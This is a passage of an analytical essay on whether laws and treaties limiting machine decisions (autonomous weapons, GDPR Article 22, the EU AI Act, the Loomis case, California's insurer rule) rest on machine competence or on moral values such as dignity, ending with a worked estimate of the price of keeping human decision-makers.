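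Artillery shells don't understand the value of life any more than robots do. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* considers how hard it is to find a feature that violates dignity and is shared by all autonomous weapons but no others. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* suggests that a precise machine that killed instantly might even be preferable on grounds of dignity, since imprecise weapons have left many people to die slowly and in agony.

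Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that a person chose where to aim the shell. That reply doesn't work for a landmine, which explodes under whoever steps on it. Asaro accepts that mines are forerunners of autonomous weapons, and most countries have banned anti-personnel mines. But the campaign against them relied heavily on the injuries they caused to farmers and children long after wars had ended, so the ban is weak evidence that governments object to killing without a human decision.

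In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins give a better explanation of why it might matter whether a human or a machine does the killing. On their view, soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked, but they give it up only to other human beings, so a commander who sends a machine attacks without the enemy's permission. Unlike most appeals to dignity, this argument counts against autonomous weapons without also counting against artillery. However, it relies on an unwritten agreement between soldiers, many of whom are conscripts who agreed to nothing, and it isn't obvious that the agreement would exclude machines.

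Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend against human dignity, but that other weapons do too and people disagree about what dignity means. She supports a ban mainly because machines can't understand what is happening around them. She sees no good reason to expect that to change, so she doesn't regard her objection as temporary. But it still rests on competence, and her main argument would fail if future machines could understand their surroundings.

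### How governments and companies argue now

The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued for limits on both grounds since 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, mainly because they could strike civilians indiscriminately. This limit is based on competence. It also wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people, both for ethical reasons and to protect civilians. It would allow other uses, such as shooting down missiles, under restrictions.

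The UN General Assembly's resolution of December 2025 mentions humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns without ranking them, which makes it easier for states to vote for it. More than 150 did, but the United States and Russia voted against. The UN's expert talks in Geneva, which continued in 2026, have concentrated on existing law. Their draft text would prohibit weapons that can't comply with the law of war, and it would require human judgment and control suited to the context. The prohibition rests on competence, but the requirement for human control could rest on either competence or moral values, and states don't have to say which.

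American policy is mostly about competence. A 2012 Pentagon directive, reissued in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing and, for certain weapons, approval by senior officials. It doesn't forbid machines from deciding to kill a person.

In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic let it use the Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, for quite different reasons. In a public statement, Dario Amodei said that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and offered to help the Pentagon with research to improve it. He even said that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. On surveillance, he said that AI could combine scattered records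 into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that doing this on a mass scale was incompatible with democratic values.

Anthropic's limit on weapons therefore rested on competence, and its limit on surveillance rested on values. A more reliable model would remove the first objection and make the second more urgent, because it would be better at spying on people. News reports that treated the two exceptions as a single moral stand missed this difference. Amodei's argument about weapons was also narrower than his November argument against government by AI, which he said he would reject even if it worked better.

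The Pentagon said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out, but that a supplier should not dictate how the armed forces carry out lawful operations. This argument is about who has the authority to set the limits, and it would apply even if Anthropic was right about its model. The government then told its agencies to stop using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued.

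### What should a treaty rest on?

One advantage of a treaty based on competence is that governments already accept the rules on distinction and proportionality. Governments that say their weapons obey these rules can be asked for evidence. But the law relies on each state to review its own new weapons, and Heyns notes that states don't have to publish the results. A government could declare that its weapon had passed and start using it. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* warns that a ban based on distinction is vulnerable to "technological fixes", and recommends putting dignity first.

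A ban based on dignity would still apply when sensors improved, and it would protect soldiers as well as civilians. The word's vagueness may help at first, since Birnbacher (2016) observes in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* that it lets fierce opponents agree. They would probably stop agreeing once they had to decide whether the treaty covered a missile that picks its own target from a list. A permanent ban could also lead to more civilian deaths if Arkin is right, and governments that believed him would be tempted to leave the treaty.

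A treaty can set a precise rule without being as precise about the reasons for it. It could forbid autonomous attacks on people and allow weapons that attack only incoming missiles. States worried about mistakes and states worried about dignity could both sign, since nobody has shown that a machine can reliably choose human targets in a crowded town. If the treaty's only stated reason were the risk of mistakes, a successful test would be grounds for repealing it. If its stated reasons also included the principle that a person must decide whom to kill, a government seeking repeal would have to argue against that principle too.

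## What reasons do laws give for reserving decisions to people?

Several laws let only people make decisions about loans, benefits, medical treatment and prison, though no treaty yet does the same for the decision to kill. These laws usually rest on more than one reason. Some of the stated reasons would disappear if machines decided well, so better machines would leave some of these laws without a purpose and hardly affect others.

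### France in 1978 and Europe in 1995

Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, finds the earliest limit of this kind in a French data-protection law of 1978. Courts could not base an assessment of someone's behaviour, even in part, on an automated profile of their personality. Government offices and companies could use such a profile as long as it wasn't the only basis for their decision. A judge sentencing a burglar therefore had to ignore the profile, while a benefits official could consider one before refusing a claim. French law still has both rules, but it now makes exceptions to the one for offices and companies.

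The law's opening article requires computing to serve citizens and not to harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. It doesn't mention mistakes. An accurate profile can threaten privacy more than an inaccurate one, so this reason would still apply if the machines improved.

In 2018 France's Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, added that a public body that lets an algorithm decide about someone must be able to explain to that person in detail how the algorithm worked. The body also may not rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the body's control and approval. If a program revised its own definition of hardship, the body could not rely solely on it until an official had approved the new definition, even if that definition was better. Like Moor's exception, this rule concerns who has the power to set standards, and a program's competence is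 not enough to satisfy it.

The French law was the model for Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. It required member states to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on an automated assessment of, for example, their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. A law could authorise exceptions if it included safeguards. Companies could also automate decisions about contracts if the person got what she had asked for or could give her point of view. Someone whose loan a program had approved had no grounds for complaint, which suggests that the drafters worried more about unfavourable decisions than about machines making decisions.

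While drafting the directive, the European Commission warned that people lose influence over powerful institutions that base decisions on a person's "data shadow", meaning the records they hold about that person. It also warned that a computer's answer looks objective, so officials may give it too much weight and abdicate their responsibility. Even if the records were complete and an excellent program made few mistakes, people would still lose influence, and officials who deferred to the program might still be abdicating their responsibility.

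### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, has a broader rule in Article 22. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may still automate a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or on consent, they must let the person ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the result. The GDPR doesn't cover criminal investigations, as Huq notes, but a separate EU directive has a similar rule for the police and criminal courts.

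In 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 prohibits in principle the decisions it covers, whether or not anyone objects. Huq and Shany both describe the article instead as an opt-out, which would protect only people who object. The court also held that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew heavily on it, so the rule can still apply to the score when a bank clerk sends out the refusal.

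Under the GDPR's preamble, organisations should use sound statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. These requirements mostly concern competence. The right to give one's view is harder to classify, because it may help a claimant reveal a mistake or simply give her some say in what happens to her. If programs stopped making mistakes, a government that cared only about mistakes could drop Article 22, but one that wanted claimants to have a say would need to keep or replace it.

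Article 22 is unchanged so far, but the EU is reconsidering it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to let organisations treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that a company could then justify automation because its business model depends on it. This seems right, since almost any online lender could make that claim. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, the digital-rights group where she works, reports that member states appeared to drop the change from an early draft. The governments agreed their position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists many changes in that position but none to Article 22. The European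 Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations could begin.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and regulates others. The bans have applied since February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the banned practices as inherently violating fundamental rights and EU values.

The EU's AI Act forbids using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or an assessment of their personality. The European Commission's *Recital 42*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, justifies this ban by the presumption of innocence: people should be judged on their actual behaviour. Better predictions would not weaken this reason, because a program that correctly predicted every burglary from people's birthplaces and childhoods would still be judging them before they had committed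 one. But as in the case of the ten people in the warehouse, the objection is more to the evidence than to the machine. It would also apply to a police officer who guessed from the same facts, although the AI Act doesn't cover him.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban doesn't cover predictions about places, predictions of administrative offences, or programs that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The Forum also describes OxRec, a program that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year. An investigation concluded that it misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases, and the justice ministry told the service to adjust the program or stop using it. Those errors are a good reason to fix or withdraw OxRec, but they wouldn't justify banning an accurate program.

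For "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits, the Act requires human oversight rather than banning them. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, so a safer program needs less of it. This limit rests almost purely on competence, although "fundamental rights" could include dignity.

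Article 14 is strictest about identifying people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But governments can waive this for policing and border control, where a false match may do the most harm, if they consider the rule disproportionate.

The benefits agency doesn't have to comply with Article 14 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reports.

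Programs that help judges research and apply the law are also high-risk. *Recital 61* adds that AI may support judges but not replace them, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This is the Act's only direct statement that a person should sentence the burglar, and the recital gives no reason for it. It does explain the high-risk label, partly by bias, errors and opacity, which better programs could reduce, and partly by the rule of law and the right to a fair trial. Recitals have no binding force of their own, and none of the Act's articles repeats the rule.

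### Britain and Canada

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been free to make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Such decisions are still largely prohibited if they use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity, unless the person explicitly consents or the law provides for them on grounds of substantial public interest. A minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

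Ministers presented the change as a way to make automation easier while keeping safeguards. If a program rejects a family's claim for benefits in Germany, the refusal is unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 applies. In England, the refusal is normally lawful as long as the family can have a person review it afterwards. This right to review doesn't depend on how often the program is wrong, so it would still apply if programs became more accurate, but it only helps families who ask for a review.

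Canada's federal government bases its requirements for human involvement on how serious and reversible a decision's effects are likely to be. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019 and revised in 2025, requires departments to assess a system's likely impact before using it and assign it one of four levels. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, where effects are moderate at most and usually reversible, but a person must make the final decision at the two upper levels, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse.

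The directive's stated aims are to reduce risks and to make decisions more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable. Excellent machines would serve these aims, but a department can't move a system to a lower level just by showing that it is more accurate than officials, because a refusal that ruins someone's life does so even if the system rarely makes mistakes. The government could defend this rule as caution about rare disasters. It could also argue that people should take responsibility for grave decisions, though it doesn't give that reason.

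### Two American limits

The most cited American case concerns COMPAS, the program that ProPublica and Northpointe disputed. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report that included his high COMPAS scores. Loomis objected that he couldn't check the scores because the company kept its formula secret, and that the scores described groups of people like him. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that courts may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also ruled that a score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely outside prison.

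The court required reports that contain COMPAS scores to warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that nobody had checked them against Wisconsin's own population, and that some studies had raised doubts about their fairness to minorities. A better and more open program would make most of these warnings unnecessary. But the court also said that the makers of COMPAS hadn't designed it to determine how severe a sentence should be. A better program wouldn't resolve that problem, because even a perfect forecast of whether a burglar will offend again doesn't show what he deserves for the burglary.

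The ruling leaves judges a lot of freedom. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and a higher court can hardly check such a claim. Huq takes the ruling to mean that a human judge must stay involved in bail as well. He also thinks defendants might invoke the constitutional right to a jury, because a right that stops a judge from replacing the jury should also stop a machine from replacing it. That limit would not depend on accuracy, since defendants keep their right to a jury even if judges are better at establishing facts.

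Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use software to approve a treatment, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change one on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's own records and the recommendation of the doctor who requested the treatment. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote the bill, argued that an algorithm can't fully understand a patient's history and needs.

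Becker's reason is about competence, and it would no longer apply if software came to understand patients' records better than insurers' doctors do. The Act has no clause that would end the limit if that happened. Legislators might still want to keep the limit for Susienka's reason, that somebody should take responsibility for such a refusal. Like a benefits program that may only grant claims, the software can waste money but can't deny anyone care. The wasted money would come from insurers and the people who pay premiums.

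### Huq's test of a general right

These laws overlap a great deal. Huq looked for a general right behind them and concluded that there isn't a good case for one. He considered decisions that governments make in large numbers and with enough past data to make useful predictions. These include welfare, hiring, bail and the predictive part of sentencing, but leave out many of the questions that courts settle at trial.

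He doubted that the line between human and machine decisions is sharp. People choose a program's data and aims, so he thought that a claim to a human decision is about when people get involved. This usefully corrects the idea that machines decide by themselves, but timing can matter a great deal to the burglar, who may want somebody to consider his case and not just the program's aims.

Huq then tests four possible grounds for the right, one of which is accuracy. He argues that machines often make fewer mistakes of both kinds, and that designers can correct a machine's biases mathematically, at least in principle, whereas people's biases are very hard to root out. He also argues that a legal right could block improvements even where people are better now. He mentions Flint, Michigan, which in 2018, under pressure from residents, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water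 pipes. People were then much less successful at finding them. On the evidence about bail and prediction, Huq is right that accuracy can't support a *general* right, but it can still support a particular limit, as it does in Dane County.

Another ground is that people should be able to take part in decisions about them and hear the reasons. Huq replies that a defendant with no legal training may find a court just as baffling as an algorithm. Officials also make many decisions without giving reasons, for example when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. These examples show that American law doesn't always require reasons, but the law could be wrong about that, and unexplained street stops are a poor example to follow. Huq's conclusion depends instead on the argument that a program can also receive a claimant's evidence and give reasons. If it does,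 this ground supports a right to a hearing and an explanation from either a person or a program.

The third ground is that good decision-making requires the state to act on reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq answers the first requirement by arguing that legislatures often change society without offering an adequate justification. He answers the second with his point that people generalise too. That point works well against the claim that machines can never treat anyone as an individual, but less well against Susienka, because she wants a responsible person and no amount of individual evidence provides one.

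Finally, automation might harm people other than the person whose case is being decided, but Huq finds that these wider effects don't justify a general right either. An individual right is also a poor remedy for them. If officials lose their skills because a program decides nearly every claim, a few claimants who insist on an official won't restore those skills, so the government would have to act for everyone.

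A weakness of Huq's method is that he asks whether each ground justifies a general right. A ground that is too weak to require a human decision on parking fines might be strong enough to require one on prison sentences. Grounds that are too weak separately might also be strong enough together, as when a sentencing program gives poor explanations for its decisions, uses only group data and leaves nobody responsible.

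### A right to a good machine

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce, instead of a right to a human decision. In The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese explains that such a decision would incorporate due process, privacy and equality. A family that lost its benefits could complain that the agency had tested its program badly or trained it on biased records. If the family won, it would be entitled to a better machine decision, but not to a decision by an official.

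A right to a well-calibrated program would help more people than a right to have an official look at one file, because fixing the program corrects everyone's decisions. But a single family can rarely show that a program is badly calibrated, since it knows only about its own refusal. The agency would have to publish error rates or let independent experts test the program. Courts would also have to decide what equality requires. Calibration in the narrow statistical sense is roughly what Northpointe claimed for COMPAS, and a right to it wouldn't address ProPublica's complaint.

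Coglianese endorses Huq's analysis. He also thinks people may eventually stop demanding human decisions and claim a right to machine decisions where these are better. To show that people can like automation, he cites eBay's automated system for resolving disputes. Customers who need it are more inclined to return to the site than customers who have never had a dispute. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because frequent customers are more likely both to have a dispute and to come back. Also, unlike eBay's customers, who can shop elsewhere, criminal defendants can't choose another court. Coglianese's stronger point is that some claimants now wait years for a perfunctory human decision.

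Huq and Moor both accept one limit that better technology may not remove. Coglianese reports that Huq concedes there may be decisions that machines can't make as well as people, such as fundamental choices between values. Huq presents this as a limit on machines' abilities, whereas Moor's similar exception concerns what machines should be allowed to decide.

### A qualified right and a human right

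Tasioulas defends a qualified right to a human decision, a more modest claim than the one Huq rejected. The right would apply to some kinds of decision, such as sentencing, but not others, such as diagnosis, and other values could outweigh it. Huq's argument that there is no general right doesn't refute this. Nor does his remark that an impersonal machine may be kinder than a contemptuous official, since a defendant still has a claim to a human judge. But the right is vague about which decisions qualify and how large a gain in accuracy would outweigh it, and a judge deciding a case would need firmer guidance.

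Shany, an international lawyer, argues that the right to a human decision is becoming a universal human right, partly because it has spread so widely. A Chinese law of 2021 lets people reject some decisions made solely by automated means, and an African Union convention that contains a version of the right took effect in 2023. He also lists the moral reasons lawmakers have given, including arbitrariness, discrimination, lack of accountability, exclusion from the decision, and the indignity of being judged without empathy on the basis of data about oneself. Since these resemble the reasons for existing human rights, he thinks the new right would fit well among them.

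Shany makes a good case that the right to a human decision could become law. His case that it should is weaker, because governments can copy one another's mistakes and some of his reasons are about competence. Discrimination by a program, for example, is a reason for a right to equal treatment, which people already have. His reasons about dignity and participation better support a permanent right for everyone, but Huq disputes them. Shany notes that lawmakers have tended not to claim broad international support for the right, though he expects this to change.

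Human rights can also support the use of machines. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, observes that people may have good reasons to insist on AI that outperforms human professionals, and could base this demand on the right to the highest attainable standard of health. A patient could then have a claim both to the better diagnosis and to one made by a person, and a list of rights wouldn't settle which claim her hospital should meet.

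### Three rights under one name

Some of the disagreement comes from the name, which covers different rights. *The right to human decision*, the 2026 machine-learning conference paper, sorts the proposals into rights to contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, rights to opt out, and rights to exclude machines from certain decisions. Britain now relies mainly on the right to contest. California bars machines from refusing treatment. Article 22 is in principle a ban, though it looks like an opt-out, and several of its exceptions provide a right to contest instead.

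An objection to one of these rights may not affect the others. Huq's argument from accuracy is strongest against exclusion, because exclusion would impose worse decisions even on people who prefer the machine. It is weaker against an opt-out for patients, because a patient who insists on a doctor bears most of the risk herself. A defendant is different, because he would choose whichever judge he expected to be more lenient, and his neighbours would bear some of the risk. Huq also suggests that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. That is a reason not to exclude machines permanently, but it is not an objection to an opt-out, because people who found machine decisions ordinary would stop using it.

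Evidence that reviewers approve too many machine decisions counts against relying on a right to contest them, but not against excluding machines, because a judge would then have no machine's answer to copy. Delay is a more serious problem for exclusion, which makes every case wait for a person, than for a right to contest that only a few people use.

Arguments for the right are just as specific. Huq describes how Catherine Taylor was also refused housing assistance after an automated check confused her with a suspect who had the same name, until one conscientious person looked into it. Her case strongly supports letting people contest a decision with someone who has the power to correct it. It gives little support for requiring a person to process every housing application, since most applicants don't share a name with a suspect. An opt-out wouldn't have helped her unless she had known beforehand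 that the check would go wrong.

A right to contest or opt out is not enough for someone who agrees with Brennan-Marquez and Henderson that citizens should judge one another. If a burglar is content to be judged by a machine, his fellow citizens lose their part in judging him without having any say. Only excluding machines from the decision would prevent that, and even exclusion may become hard to enforce. According to the conference paper, decision-makers that combine people and AI are likely to blur the line between a human decision and a machine's. A law that excludes machines from sentencing therefore has to specify whether a judge may ask one for a draft.

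## What follows when the two kinds of argument disagree?

A legislature can forbid machine decisions for several reasons without ranking them, as long as they all favour the ban. But once a program decides benefit claims better than officials do, competence becomes a reason to use it, and anyone who still wants an official to decide has to explain why that is worth the extra mistakes. One could avoid this choice by denying that competence and moral values are separate kinds of reason.

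### Are competence-based arguments really moral?

Nobody can call a machine competent without choosing a standard. In the benefits example, the agency could not tell whether the machine or the officials performed better until it had decided how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful grant. That decision is a moral one, and Johnson thinks such values are intertwined with computer decisions generally. Competence-based arguments might therefore seem to be moral arguments expressed in numbers.

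The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Once the agency has set *r*, the ratio between the two harms, at 3, whether the machine does less harm than the officials is a question of fact. Someone who opposes the machine only because it decides badly has to accept it if it turns out to do less harm. A machine that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds does less harm at every value of *r*, so people who disagree about *r* can still agree that it is better. They may still disagree about how the mistakes should fall on different groups, but Huq treats that as a question of equity, not accuracy. He adds that going back to human decisions doesn't solve this problem, because people can spread their mistakes just as unfairly and make more of them.

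### Are values-based arguments really about ability?

Someone could also try the opposite reduction and treat the moral objection as a claim about competence. Susienka says that a machine can't show a defendant recognition respect, and "can't" suggests that the machine lacks an ability, just as it might lack the ability to read handwriting. Engineers might supply it one day. Sparrow encourages this reading when he describes what a machine would need to make its own moral decisions, such as the capacity for remorse.

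We could stretch "deciding well" to include respecting the person. That would turn Susienka's argument into a competence-based one, but only by changing what the words mean. A practical difference would also remain, because an agency can estimate a program's error rate by checking enough of its decisions, but it can't learn whether the program feels remorse, however many correct decisions it checks.

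Other values-based arguments hold even if the machine has every relevant ability. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) gives the example of an AI that always knows in advance who will win an election. The country would still have to hold the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens having debated the choice and made it themselves. The AI is like a French lawyer who knows English law better than the English judges do but can't give a binding ruling in their courts.

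The distinction between competence and moral values holds, though it is less neat than the two labels suggest. The objections differ mainly in what would have to change before someone dropped them. Good enough test results would satisfy someone who worries about wrongful refusals. Someone who worries that machines can't feel remorse would need them to become a different sort of thing. No improvement in the forecaster would satisfy someone who objects to replacing an election with a forecast.

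### Four ways to combine them

If both kinds of reason count, people need a way to decide when they conflict. They could treat competence as necessary but not sufficient, and consider moral objections only if the machine is competent. Moor recommends taking the questions in that order. This rule lets people reject a sentencing program that gets the facts wrong without needing a theory of dignity, and it means no other benefit can excuse a radiation machine that kills patients. But sometimes the moral reasons favour the worse decider. If a program made slightly more mistakes than human moderators about which pictures a website should remove, the rule would require people to keep looking at pictures of torture until the program was as accurate as they were.

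Another approach is to weigh the process value of a human decision against the better outcomes a machine would produce. It is the only one of the four approaches in which the size of the gain always matters, and it surely should matter. Many people would accept a few extra mistakes to keep human officials, but not thousands. Weighing handles elections badly, though. Elections are expensive and a perfect forecast might cost almost nothing, so if an election cost enough, the government should apparently cancel it and publish the forecast. A defender of weighing can reach the right answer by giving voting enormous value, but this misdescribes the problem, which is that the forecast winner would not have been elected.

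An absolute bar rules out the machine however large the gain. This suits elections and Moor's rule that computers should never choose our basic values. It also guards against a series of small, sensible concessions that together give up something nobody would have agreed to give up at once. Asylum is a much harder case, because judges in the same court can treat similar claims very differently, as they did in Miami. Even if a machine could nearly always tell who would be in danger at home, an absolute bar would leave a refugee's life depending on which judge she got. If she would rather have the machine decide, it is hard to see how denying it to her shows her respect.

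Finally, people could leave some kinds of decisions to machines and reserve others for themselves. Tasioulas's contrast between diagnosis and sentencing suggests such a division, and *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* draws one within science. Researchers may delegate many routine choices, but people should decide which questions to pursue and what the major findings mean for us. Such a rule has the great advantage that officials can apply it without calculating anything.

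The two kinds of argument can disagree about bail. Tasioulas criticises *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, for treating bail as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. Courts may also have to consider how serious the charge is and how jail would affect the accused's dependants. If bail is a prediction, the machine should decide it on grounds of competence, but if it is a judgment about a fellow citizen's liberty, a judge should decide it on moral grounds. The court could have the judge decide after seeing the machine's prediction, but she may then override good predictions for bad reasons.

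A government doesn't have to choose one approach for everything. It could bar machines from replacing elections and still weigh advantages and disadvantages when it decides whether people or machines should handle benefit claims, where the stakes vary a lot and a wrong choice of system can be corrected. To do that, it needs some idea of the disadvantages of human decisions.

### The price of a human decision

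When *r* is 3, the machine in the original example lowers the loss by 240 units for every 10,000 claims, where one unit is the harm done by one wrongful grant. The agency is therefore justified in keeping its officials only if having a human decide a claim is worth more than 240 ÷ 10,000 = 0.024 units. This threshold is the *implied price* of a human decision. If a wrongful grant does $1,000 of harm, it is $24 a claim.

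Now let the machine improve until it gets only 4 per cent of each kind of claim wrong, and then until it makes no mistakes:

| | Officials | Original machine | Improved machine | Perfect machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused | 480 | 360 | 160 | 0 |
| Invalid claims granted | 480 | 600 | 240 | 0 |
| Loss at *r* = 3 | 1,920 | 1,680 | 720 | 0 |
| Implied price per claim | – | 0.024 | 0.12 | 0.192 |

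When the machine improves, the cost of keeping officials rises from $24 to $120 a claim, even though the officials are no worse than before. Someone who thought a human decision was well worth $24 might reasonably change her mind at $120 without valuing dignity any less.

The loss from keeping human decisions can't exceed 0.192, because even a perfect machine can only prevent the mistakes that officials make. People who want to keep human decisions therefore have a good reason to train officials better. If officials halved both their error rates, the loss couldn't exceed 0.096. These figures leave out salaries, which would probably increase the loss.

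### Who pays it?

An average per claim doesn't show who loses and who gains. If the agency keeps its officials instead of adopting the original machine, it wrongly refuses 120 more families and wrongly pays 120 fewer, so eligible families lose 360 units and taxpayers save 120. If the improved machine is available, keeping the officials leaves both groups worse off, because 320 more eligible families go without the benefit and taxpayers pay for 240 more wrongful grants.

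Families don't know beforehand whether they will be among those wrongly refused. But the agency could ask people with valid claims whether they would accept a 12 per cent chance of a wrongful refusal from an official over a 4 per cent chance from a machine. If most of them said yes, that would be a strong argument for keeping officials. If most said no, keeping officials would expose them to a higher chance of wrongful refusal for the sake of a form of respect they didn't want.

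Asking the general public is a poor substitute for asking the people affected. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the British study, participants used a scale from 0 (a public servant) to 100 (an AI program) to say which they would want to handle a claim for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. When both were equally fast and accurate, the average answer was 45.4, a slight preference for the public servant. Across all the combinations of speed and accuracy, people who received the benefit were 5.7 points less willing to use the AI than people who didn't.

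People who didn't receive the benefit also overestimated recipients' willingness to use the AI, by 4.2 points even when Dong and colleagues paid them for accurate guesses. The researchers found no good evidence that having claimed other benefits or knowing a claimant made these guesses more accurate. Recipients guessed non-recipients' answers almost exactly. A government that relied on a national poll could therefore think it was acting on claimants' wishes when it was mostly acting on other people's idea of those wishes.

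This is some evidence that the people who would suffer any extra wrongful refusals from human decisions are more willing than others to accept them. It doesn't show how many they would accept, because the program on offer never made fewer wrongful refusals than the public servants. The researchers collected the British answers in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so attitudes may have changed. The recipients were also people whose claims had succeeded, so anyone an official had wrongly refused would have been in the other group, if they took part at all.

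The wording of the question can also change people's answers. Legal Planet's *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022) points out that people may answer differently when asked whether to spend $5 million on saving a thousand sea otters than when asked whether the average person would give fifty cents. Similarly, 0.12 of a wrongful grant per claim sounds trivial in a way that 320 families without money they are entitled to does not. The agency should give people both figures.

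### Is it legitimate to put a price on this?

Governments already do something similar. The US Department of Justice's *Additional benefits of water closet clearance standards* (2010) defends a rule requiring enough space in some public toilets for wheelchair users to move onto the seat from the side, often without help. For rooms with outward-opening doors, the rule cost about $32.6 million a year more than the benefits that officials could price. They expected people with disabilities to use the new rooms 677 million times a year, so the rule was worthwhile if safety, independence and freedom from humiliation were worth just under 5 cents a visit. For rooms with inward-opening doors, which are rarer and costlier to alter, the figure was about $2.20. The department thought people would value these things at much more than 5 cents, and probably at more than $2.20.

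Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, calls this method break-even analysis. It only requires people to say whether dignity is worth more than a certain amount, not exactly what it is worth. In the toilet case, the method helped the people whose dignity was at stake, since the rule would have looked like a waste of money without it. But the public and building owners paid for other people's dignity in that case, whereas claimants who need the money pay for their own in the benefits case, so it is more important to ask them.

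Some people think any such calculation is a mistake. In *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, Bayefsky argues against putting a money value on dignity, though she sees the appeal of making agencies turn a vague idea into definite numbers. Tasioulas objects more generally that values such as fairness, friendship and justice have no common scale. If he is right, an agency cannot find the exact price at which a human decision stops being worthwhile, because no such price exists.

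Sunstein agrees that human goods differ in kind, but replies that we trade them off all the time, and that a government will spend a definite amount on a goal whether or not it admits to a figure. Likewise, an agency that keeps its officials will wrongly refuse some number of families whether or not it counts them.

I think both can be right if the implied price is treated as information about what the agency gives up, not as a formula for the decision. One could hold that keeping officials is clearly reasonable at 0.01 and clearly unreasonable at 0.19, and that reasonable people may differ over a wide range in between. Within that range, the figure doesn't determine the answer, so someone has to choose.

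Pricing is more objectionable when it means adding up what people will pay. Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, argue that agencies should count the losses people suffer when a policy offends their moral commitments, and measure those losses by willingness to pay. Even they don't think this is the main reason to protect moral values. A family applying for benefits can't pay much, so its wish for a human decision would count for little. And if strangers' preferences count, enough of them could outweigh almost any claim. Tasioulas asks why, on such a view, the Romans shouldn't have fed a few Christians to the lions if enough spectators enjoyed it.

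Sometimes, too, nobody should be calculating. Sunstein's example is a last holiday with a dying spouse. If you worked out explicitly how much the holiday was worth, you would be thinking about them in a way that hardly fits with loving them. A judge who wondered during a hearing whether the burglar was worth another ten minutes would fail him in a similar way. But a legislature has to decide how many judges to employ, and it can't do that responsibly without thinking about the cost.

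### Arguing from the wrong ground

People don't always give their real reason for opposing a machine. Someone who believes that only a person should sentence a burglar may campaign by publicising the current program's errors, because errors are easier to prove than indignities. This works until the supplier corrects them. The campaigner has then in effect accepted accuracy as the test, and the machine has passed it. If she brings up dignity only at that point, people will suspect her of looking for excuses. The campaign against autonomous weapons runs the same risk wherever it defends a permanent ban by pointing to the limitations of today's sensors.

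Giving the wrong reason for limiting machine decisions can also lead to the wrong remedy. If people who want a human judge complain only about errors, the government will pay for a better program instead. Complaints only about dignity may lead it to put a person's name on each letter without fixing the errors.

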